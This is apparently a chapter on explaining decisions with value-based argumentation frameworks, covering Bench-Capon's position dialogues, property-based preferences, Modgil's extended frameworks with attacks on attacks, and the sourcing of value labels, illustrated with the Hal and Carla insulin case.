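The methods in the last two sections need a ranking of the values, or at least a list of the arguments that an audience accepts. People often start a dispute with neither. They know a few claims they want to maintain and a few they refuse to make, and when somebody objects, they work out how they rank the values. Bench-Capon and colleagues designed a dialogue for this situation. The proponent puts forward the arguments she wants to hold. When the opponent attacks one of them, she can reply with another argument, as in an ordinary argument game, or state that one value ranks above another. If she wins, her statements describe an audience that can hold those arguments together.

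### Desired, optional and rejected arguments

Before the dialogue, someone sorts the arguments into *desired* arguments, which must be in the result, *rejected* arguments, which must stay out of it, and *optional* arguments, which may go in if they help. For example, a politician writing a manifesto might think that a tax rise would lose votes, so she rejects every argument for raising taxes, desires the arguments for her main aims, and treats the rest as optional. A party to a lawsuit desires the arguments it needs to win and the precedents no court would overturn. It rejects the arguments that would decide the case for the other side, and treats weaker precedents and disputed interpretations as optional.

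A *position* is a set that contains all the desired arguments, none of the rejected ones and possibly some optional ones. It must be admissible for at least one audience, and for that audience each optional argument in it must help to defend a desired one. The audience can be partial. The dialogue determines it, whereas the earlier methods took it as an input.

The proponent opens by playing all the desired arguments, and the players then take turns. A move consists of an argument and a set of value comparisons, either of which may be empty. Only the proponent states comparisons, which stay in force until the end of the dialogue and must not contradict one another. A player with no legal move loses.

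The opponent first looks for conflicts among the desired arguments. If one of them attacks another, the proponent can't give up either, so she has to rank the target's value above the attacker's. If the two values are the same, or she has already ranked them the other way round, she loses. Once the desired arguments are consistent, the opponent plays outside arguments that defeat a member of the position and that no member defeats in return.

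### Four replies to an attack

The replies depend on whether an attack could still fail later. An attack is *definite* if the attacker's value is the same as the target's or already ranks above it. If nobody has compared the two values, the attack also succeeds, but it isn't definite because a later comparison could make it fail.

Suppose an argument Y outside the position attacks an argument X in it. The proponent has four possible replies, which Bench-Capon and colleagues call W1 to W4.

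- **W1:** Add an optional argument that definitely attacks Y and has no conflict with the position.
- **W2:** Rank X's value above Y's, provided that Y's attack is not definite.
- **W3:** Add an optional argument that attacks Y and has no conflict with the position, and rank its value above Y's.
- **W4:** Add an optional argument that attacks Y but is in conflict with the position, along with the comparisons that make the conflicting attacks fail. If its own attack on Y is not yet definite, rank its value above Y's as well.

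The proponent tries W1 to W4 in order, which Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne, in *Explaining preferences with argument positions* (2005), describe as "ascending order of commitment". Every argument she adds brings its own attackers, which she may have to answer. Every comparison she states limits what she can say later, and Doutre and colleagues count this as the heavier commitment. In W1 she only adds an argument, in W2 she only states a comparison, and in W3 she does both. W4 requires further comparisons to make the new argument fit with the old ones.

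A proponent who follows this order plans only one move ahead, so she can end up with a larger position than she needs. Take the four-argument version of Hal's case, with A, that Hal was justified, as the only desired argument. B, that it is wrong to infringe property rights, is rejected, and C and D are optional. The opponent plays B. The proponent can reply with C, the promise of compensation, under W1 without comparing values, because C has the same value as B. The opponent then plays D, that no one should die of poverty, against C. Nothing attacks D, so the proponent has to use W2 and rank property above life. She finishes with A and C. If she had answered B with W2, she would have made the opposite ranking, life above property, and finished with A alone.

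### The five-value example

The main example in the 2007 paper has sixteen arguments and five values, v1 to v5. The letters below apply only to this example and are the argument labels used in the 2005 report by Bench-Capon and colleagues.

| Value | Arguments |
|---|---|
| v1 | a, b, e, i, m |
| v2 | c, f, h, k, l, q |
| v3 | j, n |
| v4 | g |
| v5 | o, p |

The desired arguments are c, f, i, l, m, n, o and p. After playing these, the proponent answers six attacks.

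| Attack | Attacker's value against target's value | Reply | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| m on n | v1 against v3 | makes the attack fail | v3 above v1 |
| b on c | v1 against v2 | W1: adds a, which attacks b | none |
| e on f | v1 against v2 | W2 | v2 above v1 |
| h on i | v2 against v1 | W3: adds g, which attacks h | v4 above v2 |
| j on g | v3 against v4 | W2 | v4 above v3 |
| k on l | v2 against v2 | W4: adds j, which attacks k | v3 above v2, v3 above v5 |

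The first comparison is unavoidable because both m and n are desired, so any audience for these arguments has to rank v3 above v1. The proponent can answer b with an argument of the same value, so she needs no comparison there. She has no such answer to e, so she states that v2 ranks above v1.

That statement immediately limits her next reply. The next attacker, h, has value v2 and attacks i, which has value v1. W2 would require her to rank v1 above v2, but she has just said the opposite. She therefore has to bring in g and rank v4 above v2 so that g defeats h. Preferences between single arguments would not link the two replies in this way, because someone who merely preferred f to e could still have preferred i to h.

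Adding g exposes her to an attack from j, which she stops by ranking v4 above v3. She could instead have defeated j with one of her own arguments, but then she could not have used j in the last exchange, where she needs it. There, k attacks l, and no ranking can stop the attack because both have the value v2. The optional argument j can defeat k if v3 ranks above v2. But o, a desired argument with the value v5, attacks j, so v3 must also rank above v5. Another desired argument, i, also attacks j, but that attack already fails because of the first comparison.

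Taken strictly, the rules don't let the opponent play j against g. At that point, o defeats j, since nobody has yet compared v3 with v5. Leaving the exchange out doesn't change the result, because adding j at the end would require "v4 above v3" anyway.

The dialogue ends with six comparisons. Four of them, "v4 above v3", "v3 above v2", "v2 above v1" and "v3 above v5", imply the other two. They put v4 first, v3 second and v2 above v1, but v5 can be above, between or below v2 and v1. This leaves 3 of the 120 complete rankings. The position of v5 among the last three places does not affect any of the attacks in the table.

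Four comparisons are enough to describe the audience, but all six help explain it because each corresponds to a particular attack. "v3 above v1" follows from two of the others, but a reader who saw only those two would not learn that this preference keeps m from defeating n. Bench-Capon and colleagues think the main advantage of the dialogue form is that it shows why each comparison and each optional argument is needed.

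### What a won dialogue proves

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the dialogue is sound and complete, first for each of its two stages and then for the whole. If the proponent wins, her arguments form a position, and her comparisons describe an audience for it. If there is at least one desired argument and some position exists, she wins at least one dialogue.

Completeness guarantees only that a winning dialogue exists. The proponent may choose badly, get stuck and have to backtrack, so one lost dialogue doesn't show that the desired arguments are untenable. Some backtracking is to be expected, since deciding whether a given argument is accepted under at least one ranking is NP-complete. Doutre and colleagues say that the first three replies take little computation and that the difficulty arises with the fourth, though the 2007 paper warns that a bad choice under any of the four can force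 the proponent to backtrack. It suggests answering an attacker with an argument of the same value where possible, because that defeat holds under any ranking, and preferring comparisons that keep optional arguments available, as the proponent did with j.

The soundness theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose the desired arguments are c and f, and the only attacks from outside are those in the first two rows of the table, b on c and e on f. The proponent answers b by adding a, then answers e by ranking v2 above v1. That ranking also makes b's attack on c fail, so a no longer defends anything. The proponent's set is still admissible, but it isn't a position, because every optional argument in a position must defend a desired one. If the opponent had raised e first, b could not have attacked c, and the proponent would not have added a. Anyone who uses the dialogue as an explanation should therefore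 check at the end for arguments that are no longer needed.

The final comparisons need not be sufficient in the sense of the previous section, and assuming that they are is a more serious mistake. Suppose the town council desires both x, the argument for keeping the street camera, and w, the argument from the insurance discount. Nobody has compared cost with privacy, so w defeats y, the argument from privacy, and the opponent has no legal move. The proponent wins without stating any comparison, even though the council would remove the camera if it ranked privacy first. The theorem covers only an audience that has compared no values, not the rankings it might later adopt.

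The rules would close the gap if they let the opponent play any attacker that the position does not *definitely* attack, and let the proponent reply by stating the comparison that makes one of her existing attacks definite. In the camera example, the opponent would then play y, and the proponent would have to rank either cost or safety above privacy.

### Naming properties instead of ranking values

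A person can also change her mind about an argument because somebody draws her attention to something, without changing how much she cares about it. Booth, Kaci and Rienstra, in *Property-based Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2013), build a dialogue on this idea, using a model of rational choice by Dietrich and List. Each argument has a set of properties, which may include the values it promotes. A fixed *weighing relation* records which combinations of properties are better than others. The *motivational state* is the set of properties the person currently attends to, and only these count when she compares two arguments. An attack is *disabled* if the target is strictly better than the attacker on those properties, and *enabled* otherwise.

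The example has six arguments and three properties, R, G and B. R and G each have a weight of 1, and B has a weight of −2. An argument's score is the total weight of its properties that the person attends to.

| Argument | Properties | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | none |
| b | B | a, c |
| c | R | b |
| d | R | a |
| e | B, G | d |
| f | none | e |

At the start, the person attends to nothing, so every argument scores 0 and every attack is enabled. The proponent wants a accepted.

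1. The opponent attacks a with b, and the proponent answers with c. The opponent attacks c with b again. The proponent names R, which raises c to 1 and leaves b at 0, so b's attack on c is disabled.
2. The opponent attacks a with d. The proponent would like to answer with e, but d has R too and now scores 1, while e scores 0. She names G, which raises e to 1. The attack is enabled again, and she plays e.
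3. The opponent attacks e with f. This attack is already disabled, because e scores 1 and f scores 0, so the proponent doesn't need to name anything else. The opponent concedes.

The person now attends to R and G. There are eight possible motivational states, and a is accepted in this one only.

Naming R solved one problem and caused another, because it temporarily removed the attack by e on d. A new value comparison can make a successful attack fail but never revives a failed one, whereas a newly named property can do either. Booth and colleagues therefore require that every attack the proponent has used stays enabled to the end, and that every attack she has disabled stays disabled.

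With that rule, the dialogue is sound and complete, meaning that an argument belongs to the grounded extension in some motivational state if and only if the proponent has a winning dialogue of this kind. Booth and colleagues call such an argument *weakly accepted*, and *strongly accepted* if it is in the grounded extension in every state. Only f is strongly accepted here.

They also give a shorter dialogue for a, in which the proponent names R and G together when she disables b's attack on c. It proves the same thing but explains it less well, since neither b nor c has the property G. They call a dialogue *relevant* if the proponent names only properties of the two arguments in the attack she is enabling or disabling. If every combination of properties is a possible state, every weakly accepted argument has a relevant dialogue. Relevance puts each property next to the attack it affects, as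 the annotated tree does with comparisons.

### Attention and ranking

Suppose, ignoring the insurance discount, that the council gives privacy more weight than safety, but nobody has mentioned the private gardens. The council attends only to safety, so x scores higher than y, and y's attack is disabled. When a resident mentions the gardens, the council attends to both values. Privacy weighs more, so the council decides against the camera.

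In a value-based framework, the council appears to rank safety above privacy in the first decision and below it in the second. In the property-based model, the weights are the same throughout. To contest the first decision, the resident would need to persuade the council to care more about privacy if it had ranked safety higher, but would only need to mention the gardens if it had overlooked them.

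The proponent can also manipulate the listener's attention, and the rules of this dialogue favour her because only she can name properties. In the example, e also has B, the property with negative weight, but the proponent does not name it. If the opponent could name B, e would drop to −1 while d stayed at 1. This would disable e's attack on d, so d would defeat a. The proponent could not reverse this, since all three properties would then be under consideration. An explanation of a that lists only R and G is accurate but omits that a depends on the listener not noticing B. It should list both the properties that the proponent names and those that must go unnoticed.

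### Explanation and rationalisation

Critics could object that all these dialogues start from the desired conclusion and search for a value ranking under which the arguments for it are accepted. That ranking may have had nothing to do with the decision, in which case it is a rationalisation.

Suppose the judge in Hal's case found for him because she ranks life above property. Someone then runs the dialogue to explain her verdict, with A as the desired argument. Under W1 to W4, as above, the dialogue ends with C in the position and property ranked above life. Every move is legal and the position is sound, but the explanation reverses the judge's ranking. Carla would read it and ask whether Hal has any money, though the answer would make no difference to this judge.

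The proponent can also choose facts that suit her case. In an appendix, Bench-Capon and colleagues replay the dispute with twelve arguments and four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's money and Carla's money. In two of the dialogues, Hal has no money. Coleman's side argues that Hal should not take the insulin, and wins by ranking Carla's life above Hal's money and adding that Carla has no money either. Christie's side argues that Hal should take it, and wins by ranking Hal's life above Carla's money and adding that Carla has money and should buy more insulin. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that, if forced to choose, Coleman favours Carla and Christie favours Hal.

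The dialogues don't establish that, because the two comparisons are compatible. Anyone who ranks both lives above both people's money agrees with each of them. The two positions differ on whether Carla has money, and each side assumed the answer it needed. If she has none, Christie's side loses its reply and can save its claim by ranking Hal's life above Carla's. Only then would the dialogue show a preference for Hal. Bench-Capon and colleagues say that the parties must accept what they know to be true, and they enforce this by making known facts desired arguments. Here they did so for Hal's money but not for Carla's.

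Doutre and colleagues would reply that the charge of rationalisation assumes people already have a ranking for the dialogue to misreport. They take this from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in *Rationality in Action* (2001) that a ranking of values is acceptable as an explanation after the event, but that people don't have it before they start to reason. Preferences, he wrote, "are typically the product of practical reasoning". Doutre and colleagues add that people may have no conscious understanding of their value preferences outside situations where they have to reason. On this view, a judge who has never compared life with property doesn't misreport anything when she ranks them in answer to an objection, because she is forming the ranking as she answers.

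According to Metapsychology's review of *Rationality in Action*, Searle goes further and denies that a person's beliefs and desires are ever sufficient causes of a rational action. If he is right, even a ranking that the judge held beforehand would not have produced her verdict by itself, so Carla would be wrong to look for "the ranking that caused the decision". She could still ask which consideration the judge acted on, but she can't learn that from a dialogue that someone else played afterwards.

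Searle's point is therefore a good defence of the dialogue when the person deciding plays the proponent herself and has not yet made up her mind, but a weak one when she has already decided and a program or a lawyer plays on her behalf. Searle also says only that preferences are *typically* products of reasoning. A council that published its priorities last year already had a ranking when it made this year's decision, and an explanation of the decision can misstate that ranking.

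For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether anyone ever held the ranking. A lawyer preparing a case can use the dialogue to find out which values the court would have to put first for her client to win, and which of the debatable precedents she needs. In one appendix dialogue, Hal wants to take the insulin and keep his money, but he can do both only by ranking his own money above Carla's. Once he sees that he would have to state this preference, he may prefer to pay. Bench-Capon and colleagues also suggest using the method to show how courts implicitly resolved value clashes in past cases. That use is more doubtful, since a past verdict may fit several rankings and the dialogue stops at the first one it finds.

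A ranking formed during a dialogue should at least bind the person who formed it. If the judge ranks property above life to justify Hal, Carla's lawyer can hold the judge to that ranking in the next case. The judge may also have to give reasons for the ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon treat rankings as a subject for argument in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*.

### Holding the proponent to a recorded ranking

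If the audience's ranking is already fixed, a few changes to the rules prevent the dialogue from inventing another one.

1. Record the audience's comparisons, and the facts it accepts, before the dialogue begins.
2. Start with no comparisons in force, and let the proponent state only comparisons that are in the record or follow from it.
3. Let the opponent play any attacker that defeats a member of the position, unless the position definitely attacks it.
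4. Let the proponent also reply by stating a recorded comparison that makes an existing member's attack definite.

Under rule 2, an attack succeeds until the proponent states the comparison that stops it, so each comparison appears at the point where she needs it. Putting the whole record in force at the start would be simpler, but the opponent could then play only attacks that succeed under the full ranking, and the failed attacks would disappear, as they do from the plain tree.

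In Hal's case with life ranked first, the proponent may begin by answering B with C. If the opponent replies with D, the proponent can defend C only by ranking property above life, which the record doesn't allow. She then has to go back and answer B by ranking life above property, which is the judge's actual reason. With property ranked first, the same opening succeeds, and the explanation correctly includes both C and the preference that defends it against D.

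In the camera example, let x be the only desired argument and w an optional one. Without a record, the proponent answers y under W2 with "safety above privacy", even for a council that ranks privacy first and has taken the camera down. With a record, she can say this only for the three rankings that put safety above privacy. For a council that ranks cost first, privacy second and safety third, she must move on to W3, add w and say that cost ranks above privacy. For a council that ranks privacy first, she has no reply and loses.

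These rules also reduce the computation. A complete record normally gives a single accepted set, which is quick to find. The proponent can take all her arguments from this set and never have to backtrack, because it contains an answer to every attack that succeeds under the full ranking, and the record contains the comparison that makes every other attack fail.

If the record of an audience's preferences is incomplete, the proponent can get stuck on a pair of values that the audience has never compared. The rules could let her add a comparison at that point, as long as the explanation marks it as new. Carla would then see which comparisons the judge brought to the case and which the judge adopted to decide it. This is compatible with Searle's view and avoids presenting a new preference as an old one.

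The record shows that the audience held a value preference before the decision, but not that the preference influenced the decision. For the council that ranks safety first, cost second and privacy third, either "safety above privacy" or "cost above privacy" was enough to justify the decision. The first appears in the dialogue because the proponent tries W2 before W3. To find out which of them influenced the councillors, a resident would have to look outside the framework, for example at the minutes of the meeting.

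## Giving reasons for the ranking, the value labels and the attacks

A judge can record that she ranks life above property, and an explanation can cite that record at the point where Carla's objection fails. Carla may still ask why life ranks higher. Neither the annotated tree nor the dialogues in which a proponent simply states a preference explain this. The tree also includes no reasons for the value assigned to each argument, the facts assumed to hold or the attacks between arguments.

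### Arguments that attack attacks

In Dung's frameworks, an argument can attack only another argument. Gabbay says that networks in which an arrow can point at another arrow originated in his own 2005 work. Modgil's *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009) applies this idea to preferences by letting an argument that X is preferable to Y attack Y's attack on X.

An *extended argumentation framework* is a triple ⟨Args, R, D⟩, where Args is a set of arguments, R contains the attacks between them, and D contains the attacks on attacks. The one condition is that if one argument attacks X's attack on Y and another attacks Y's attack on X, the two must also attack each other, because they express opposite preferences.

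Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this with two people discussing the weather in London. The BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. One speaker says that the BBC is more trustworthy. The other replies that CNN has the better statistical record, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This last argument attacks the trustworthiness argument's attack on the statistical argument. The statistical argument is therefore accepted, CNN's forecast defeats the BBC's, and the speakers should expect rain.

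Defeat no longer depends on an audience but on a set S of arguments that somebody holds:

X *defeats* Y relative to S if and only if X attacks Y and no member of S attacks that attack.

A conflict-free set may contain both an argument and its attacker, as in Bench-Capon's frameworks, but only if the attack is one-way and the set also contains an argument that targets that attack. Anyone who accepts both arguments must therefore also accept a preference that permits this.

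Defending an argument is more complicated when attacks can themselves be attacked. Suppose Y defeats X, and Z, a member of a set S of arguments, defeats Y. Another argument may attack Z's attack on Y, so S must defeat that argument too, and this further defeat may need defending in the same way. Modgil and Bench-Capon call a set of defeats that answers all such attacks a *reinstatement set*. X is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that defeats X, a member of S defeats that argument and this defeat has a reinstatement set.

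### Turning the ranking into arguments

Modgil and Bench-Capon put a value-based framework into this form by arranging it in three levels.

1. The bottom level contains the ordinary arguments and their attacks.
2. The middle level contains "v ranks above w" and "w ranks above v" for every two values. These attack each other, and "v ranks above w" also attacks every attack by an argument with value w on an argument with value v.
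3. The top level contains one argument that stands for the audience. Where two middle-level arguments attack each other, it attacks the attack that goes against the audience's ranking.

A framework of this kind is *hierarchical*. Arguments attack only arguments on their own level, attacks on attacks come only from the level directly above, and nothing attacks an attack on the top level. The accepted ordinary arguments are the same as in the value-based framework, but the hierarchical framework needs k(k − 1) middle-level arguments for k values, or 90 for ten values.

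The audience argument doesn't give Carla a reason, since it only repeats that this judge ranks life above property. But the definition leaves room for other arguments on the upper levels, so a reason can take its place. In the four-argument version of Hal's case, let R be "life ranks above property" and R′ "property ranks above life". Let J be the reason "Carla can replace her insulin, but nobody can give Hal his life back". There are then three attacks on attacks:

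- R attacks B's attack on A.
- R′ attacks D's attack on C.
- J attacks the attack by R′ on R.

Nothing attacks C's attack on B, because both arguments carry the value property.

### Rewriting the result as an ordinary framework

Dispute trees need a framework in which arguments attack only arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon get one by replacing each attack of X on Y with a chain:

X attacks "not X", which attacks "X defeats Y", which attacks Y.

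Here "not X" means X is not acceptable. Any argument that attacked the original attack now attacks "X defeats Y" instead. If X is accepted, "not X" is rejected. "X defeats Y" is then accepted and Y is rejected, unless an accepted preference attacks "X defeats Y".

For Hal, the extended framework has seven arguments, five attacks between arguments and three attacks on attacks. The rewritten framework has 17 arguments, 18 attacks and a single preferred extension, which contains A, B, D, R and J along with four of the helper arguments, such as "D defeats C". Removing the helpers and the two upper-level arguments from this extension leaves the familiar result for a judge who ranks life first.

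Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that, for hierarchical frameworks, an original argument belongs to some preferred extension of the extended framework if and only if it belongs to some preferred extension of the rewritten one, and that the same is true of belonging to every preferred extension. The proof starts at the top level, where there are no attacks on attacks, and works down. Since the rewritten framework is an ordinary one, the theorem about admissible dispute trees applies to it, so A has an admissible tree exactly when the recorded arguments, including those about the ranking, can defend it. The theorem doesn't cover whether J is a good reason or whether somebody left out a better opposing reason.

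Modgil and Bench-Capon (2011), in *Metalevel argumentation*, extend the method by treating statements such as "X is justified", "X is rejected" and "X attacks Y" as arguments. The standard argument games can then be used for several other extensions of Dung's theory, including value-based frameworks. The arguments about a ranking can also come from a different logic than the arguments they rank.

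### What the new tree adds

This is the tree for A in the rewritten framework.

- **A**: Hal was justified.
  - **B defeats A.**
    - **R**: Life ranks above property.
      - **R′ defeats R.**
        - **J**: Carla can replace her insulin, but nobody can give Hal his life back.

The proponent has answered every objection, and nothing attacks J. This tree has five nodes, whereas the annotated tree has two (A and B's failed attack). But the larger tree gives Carla a reason for the comparison and shows her the rival ranking that the reason overcame.

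The tree grows quickly when the defence is longer. Suppose another judge ranks property first because of J′, the argument that nobody can plan a life if others may take what they depend on. J′ attacks R's attack on R′. The tree for A then passes through "B defeats A", "not B", B, "C defeats B", "not C", C, "D defeats C", R′ and "R defeats R′" before it reaches J′. It has eleven nodes, compared with four in the annotated tree, and six of them are helpers that nobody would say aloud.

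It is better to compute with the rewritten framework and then convert the result back into an annotated tree, with each reason placed below the comparison it supports.

- **A** (life)
  - **B** (property) attacks A and fails: life ranks above property.
    - **J**: Carla can replace her insulin, but nobody can give Hal his life back.

This adds one line. If somebody has also offered a reason for the opposite ranking, it belongs beside J, because folding otherwise hides it.

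Only someone who wants an attack to fail has to give a reason. When property ranks first, B's attack on A succeeds without R′, because "B defeats A" holds unless the proponent can establish R.

### Winning without choosing a ranking

If nobody offers a reason, J and J′ are both absent, and R and R′ attack each other. This gives two preferred extensions, {R, A, B, D} and {R′, A, C, D}, both of which contain A.

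In the value-based framework, a judge who had not ranked life against property had to reject A. Here the open question is part of the framework, and she accepts A whichever she ranks higher. Modgil and Bench-Capon show that, in general, if the top level has an argument for every complete ranking, the objectively acceptable arguments are those in every preferred extension. This takes k! arguments for k values, which is practical only when k is small. With more than two values, one can't leave the top level empty, because nothing would stop somebody from accepting safety above privacy, privacy above cost and cost above safety together.

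Modgil and Bench-Capon criticise earlier dialogue games for making the proponent commit to a ranking even when her argument wins under every ranking. Their game avoids this by letting a player withdraw an argument if she has another line of defence. Their example is a cycle of three arguments, but the same moves work for this version of Hal, in which R and R′ attack each other directly.

1. The proponent plays A, and the opponent plays "B defeats A".
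2. The proponent plays R. The opponent can attack it only with R′.
3. The proponent withdraws R and plays "not B". The opponent plays B.
4. The proponent plays "C defeats B", and the opponent plays "not C".
5. The proponent plays C. The opponent would like to play "D defeats C", but R′ attacks it, and she has already committed herself to R′.

The opponent has no other answer to R, so she can't withdraw R′. The proponent wins, and only the opponent has committed to a ranking. In effect, the proponent has told Carla that her objection fails if life ranks first, and that compensation answers it if property ranks first.

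### Where the reasons stop

Critics can object that J only moves the problem up a level. If Carla replies with J′, the two reasons attack each other, and somebody has to say which matters more. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow for a fourth level where this can be argued. But an argument at that level, such as that irreplaceable losses matter more than insecurity, is as open to dispute as J was. Any reason for a ranking therefore seems to require a further ranking of that reason against opposing ones.

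The formal theory doesn't remove this regress. A hierarchical framework has a top level by definition, so the reasons stop there. *Argumentation with justified preferences* uses a sequence of frameworks, each of which justifies the preferences used in the next. Every criterion for ranking arguments has a *guard*, which is the information that an earlier framework must establish before the criterion applies. Some criteria have an empty guard, so they always apply. The sequence begins with those, so it also relies on preferences that are given without justification.

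Arguing in a circle, with R defending the argument that defends it, doesn't work either. Even if J appeals to life and J′ to property, R's ranking of life above property can't settle the matter in favour of J, because R is on a lower level of the hierarchy than J.

The usual reply is that a dispute stops when nobody has a further objection. J needs support only if somebody challenges it. If Carla accepts that a life is harder to replace than insulin, nothing is left to explain to her. Bench-Capon's *The Long and Winding Road* supports this view by contrasting a proof, which is an object to understand and admire, with argumentation, which is an activity people have to take part in.

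The reply is convincing as an account of explanation, because nobody expects a judge to answer objections that no one has raised. But the reply makes the force of an explanation depend on who had a chance to object. The tree ends at J whether Carla agreed with J or never heard it, so an explanation should include which of the two happened.

If J and J′ both stand and nobody can add anything, the two preferred extensions remain. A belongs to both, so the judge can find for Hal without choosing between J and J′. C belongs to only one, so whether Hal must pay depends on that choice. To explain an order to pay honestly, the judge would have to admit to choosing J′ over J without a further reason. The regress is therefore a problem only for outcomes that depend on the disputed ranking.

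### Where a value label comes from

An argument's value label does as much work as the ranking, and Carla may want to dispute it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive labels from a scheme for arguments about what to do:

In the circumstances, we should perform the action, to achieve a result that will realise a goal and so promote a value.

For A, the circumstances are that Hal has lost his insulin and is close to a coma. The action is to use Carla's insulin, the result is that he gets his dose, the goal is to survive, and the value is life. Older schemes by Douglas Walton went straight from a goal to an action. They let a critic ask whether there was another way to reach the goal but gave no basis for calling one way better.

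Seventeen *critical questions* go with the scheme, and each is a way of attacking an argument. Several of them test the label:

- Does the goal promote the value stated?
- Does the action have a side effect that demotes this value or another one?
- Does the action also promote some other value?
- Is the value a legitimate one?

Carla can't relabel A merely because the label hurts her case. She has to answer one of these questions in her favour. For instance, if there was an open pharmacy next door, Hal would have survived without her insulin, and taking it only saved him the price of his own. A would then promote his money rather than his life.

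Atkinson and Bench-Capon also formalize the scheme. A diagram shows the possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one to another, and a table records whether each step promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. A program can check a label against the table. This finds labels that contradict the table, but it misses any mistakes somebody made when filling it in.

Readers can't spot a wrong value label in a plain tree, because the tree doesn't show values. In an annotated tree, they can spot one by comparing the label with what the argument is about. For example, in the six-argument version of Hal's case with property ranked first, one line reads "C (property) attacks F (life) and succeeds: property ranks above life." But C answers F by removing the danger to Carla, which concerns her life rather than her property.

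Labels can also be too coarse. A and F both have the value life, so F's attack on A succeeds under every ranking. But A is about Hal's life and F is about Carla's. If these were separate values, the attack would fail for an audience that ranked Hal's life above Carla's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard choosing the values as part of formulating the problem. Researchers have tried general lists, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but values made up for the problem at hand remain common. When an attack is marked "same value", the label is therefore worth checking, because it may reflect only how finely somebody divided the values.

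### Arguments that promote several values

C seems to promote both property and life, but Bench-Capon's definition allows each argument only one value. This limit can hide the reason for a choice, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version of an old puzzle shows. A farmer has to get a dog, a chicken and some seeds across a river in a boat that holds one of them at a time. At one stage, he could make progress by taking either the seeds or the dog. He takes the dog because he enjoys its company, although friendship is his lowest value.

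A framework with one value per argument can't explain this choice, because the combination of progress and friendship decided it. If the arguments for the seeds and the dog both carry the value progress, they defeat each other. If the argument for the dog carries friendship instead, it loses, because progress ranks higher. Giving the dog two arguments, one for each value, leaves a tie between the seeds and the dog.

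Kaci and van der Torre let an argument promote several values or none. The ordinary definition of defeat doesn't cover these cases, because it compares a single value of the attacker with a single value of the target. They therefore use the value preferences to rank the arguments first, and an attack fails if the target ranks above the attacker. They have two main ways of building this ranking. The *optimistic* method ranks each argument as high as the preferences allow, and takes "property above life" to mean that the highest-ranked argument for property ranks above the highest-ranked argument for life. The *pessimistic* method ranks each argument as low as the preferences allow, and compares the lowest-ranked arguments for the two values instead.

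Applying both methods to the six-argument version of Hal's case, with property ranked above life, gives opposite results for A.

| How the framework records C | Is A accepted? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Property only | yes | C defeats B and F |
| Life only | no | C's attack on B fails, so B defeats A |
| Both values, optimistic method | no | C ranks with the arguments from life, below B, so its attack on B fails |
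| Both values, pessimistic method | yes | C ranks with the arguments from property, so it defeats B and F |
| Two arguments, one for each value | yes | one defeats B, the other defeats F, and E defends the second against D |

In the last row, A is accepted but the explanation changes. The new argument from life answers F, but D successfully attacks this new argument because D also has the value life. The proponent now needs E, that poverty is no defence for theft, to defeat D. Bench-Capon called E unnecessary, which was correct given his label on C. A mistake in a label can therefore make the explanation wrong without changing the verdict.

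The methods also give different results in Kaci and van der Torre's example about watching football before an exam. Given the same three value preferences, the optimistic method accepts the argument about the exam, while the pessimistic method does not settle the choice between it and the argument for watching the game to discuss it with friends. Neither method always accepts more arguments than the other. An explanation that uses several values per argument should therefore name the method as well as the preferences.

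Another mistake can still go unnoticed. Suppose one argument promotes v1 and v2, another promotes v1 and v3, and a third promotes v2 and v3. Under the optimistic reading, no ranking of these arguments satisfies the value ranking v1, v2, v3, because "v1 above v2" puts the second argument above the first, while "v1 above v3" puts the first above the second. Kaci and van der Torre's procedure then treats all three arguments as equal. An explanation that included the value ranking would therefore cite comparisons that had no effect.

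### Facts that outrank every value

The rule that every audience must rank fact highest matters most for a judge who ranks life first among the other values and so rejects A because of F, the danger to Carla. G, the argument that Carla has abundant insulin, would not defeat F if the judge could rank life above fact. Her concern for life would then lead her to keep rejecting A because of a danger that didn't exist, which Bench-Capon calls wishful thinking.

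Atkinson and Bench-Capon base the rule on a distinction from Searle. Beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one world. Through their actions, people try to make the world fit what they want, and they may reasonably want different things. A ranking of life over property therefore needs a reason such as J, while the rules already rank fact over life.

The explanation will not show whether G is false. The annotated tree has the line "G (fact) attacks F (life) and succeeds: fact ranks above life," whether Carla had ten vials or none. Only another factual argument could defeat G, and if nobody has recorded one, the branch ends with G. Carla can at least see from the tree which fact to check.

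The rule also makes it dangerous to label a value judgement as a fact. Suppose somebody rewords B as "the law forbids taking other people's property" and labels it a fact, which in a sense it is. In the four-argument version, B then defeats A under every ranking of life and property, and C can no longer defeat B. Readers would see the label "fact" beside B in the annotated tree, and could use the critical questions to work out why it is wrong. A fact can count against an action by showing, for example, that the circumstances are different or that the action will not have the promised result. The legal ban shows neither, and it counts against Hal only if somebody adds that respect for the law, or for property, matters more than his life, which is a comparison of values.

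### Duplicated and missing attacks

An attack graph can contain so many attacks that a reader can't see what is in dispute. *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks* (Prakken 2013) gives the example of a patient who was injured in an appendicitis operation and claims compensation. Such operations aren't usually risky, so the injury suggests negligence. But they are risky for patients with bad circulation, and two tests gave conflicting results on whether this patient had it.

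Building the arguments step by step from the rules and the evidence gives ten arguments and seven attacks, although the case looks like it has only three arguments. The argument for compensation contains the argument for negligence, which contains the argument that the operation wasn't risky, so anything that attacks the last also attacks the other two. Someone deciding the case from the graph might think she had to judge seven attacks, when four are enough and the other three are copies. Prakken instead explains an argument through its parts. The claim for compensation stands because the argument for negligence stands, and that argument stands because the second test defeats the only evidence that the operation was risky.

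Duplicates are visible in a tree because the same objection recurs with different targets. A mistaken attack on one of the proponent's arguments is also visible, because it appears in the tree and the reader can ask how the one argument counts against the other. But a reader can't see a missing attack in the tree, which is complete with respect to the recorded attacks and so looks finished even if nobody thought of an objection.

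The critical questions can serve as a checklist for finding such gaps. One is whether there was another way to realise the same goal. Bench-Capon's model of Hal's case has eight arguments, A to H, but none of them is that Hal could have called an ambulance. That argument would have the value life, as A does, so its attack on A would succeed under both rankings. Hal would then lose unless somebody could reply that there was no time.

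## Putting the explanation into words and letting people contest it

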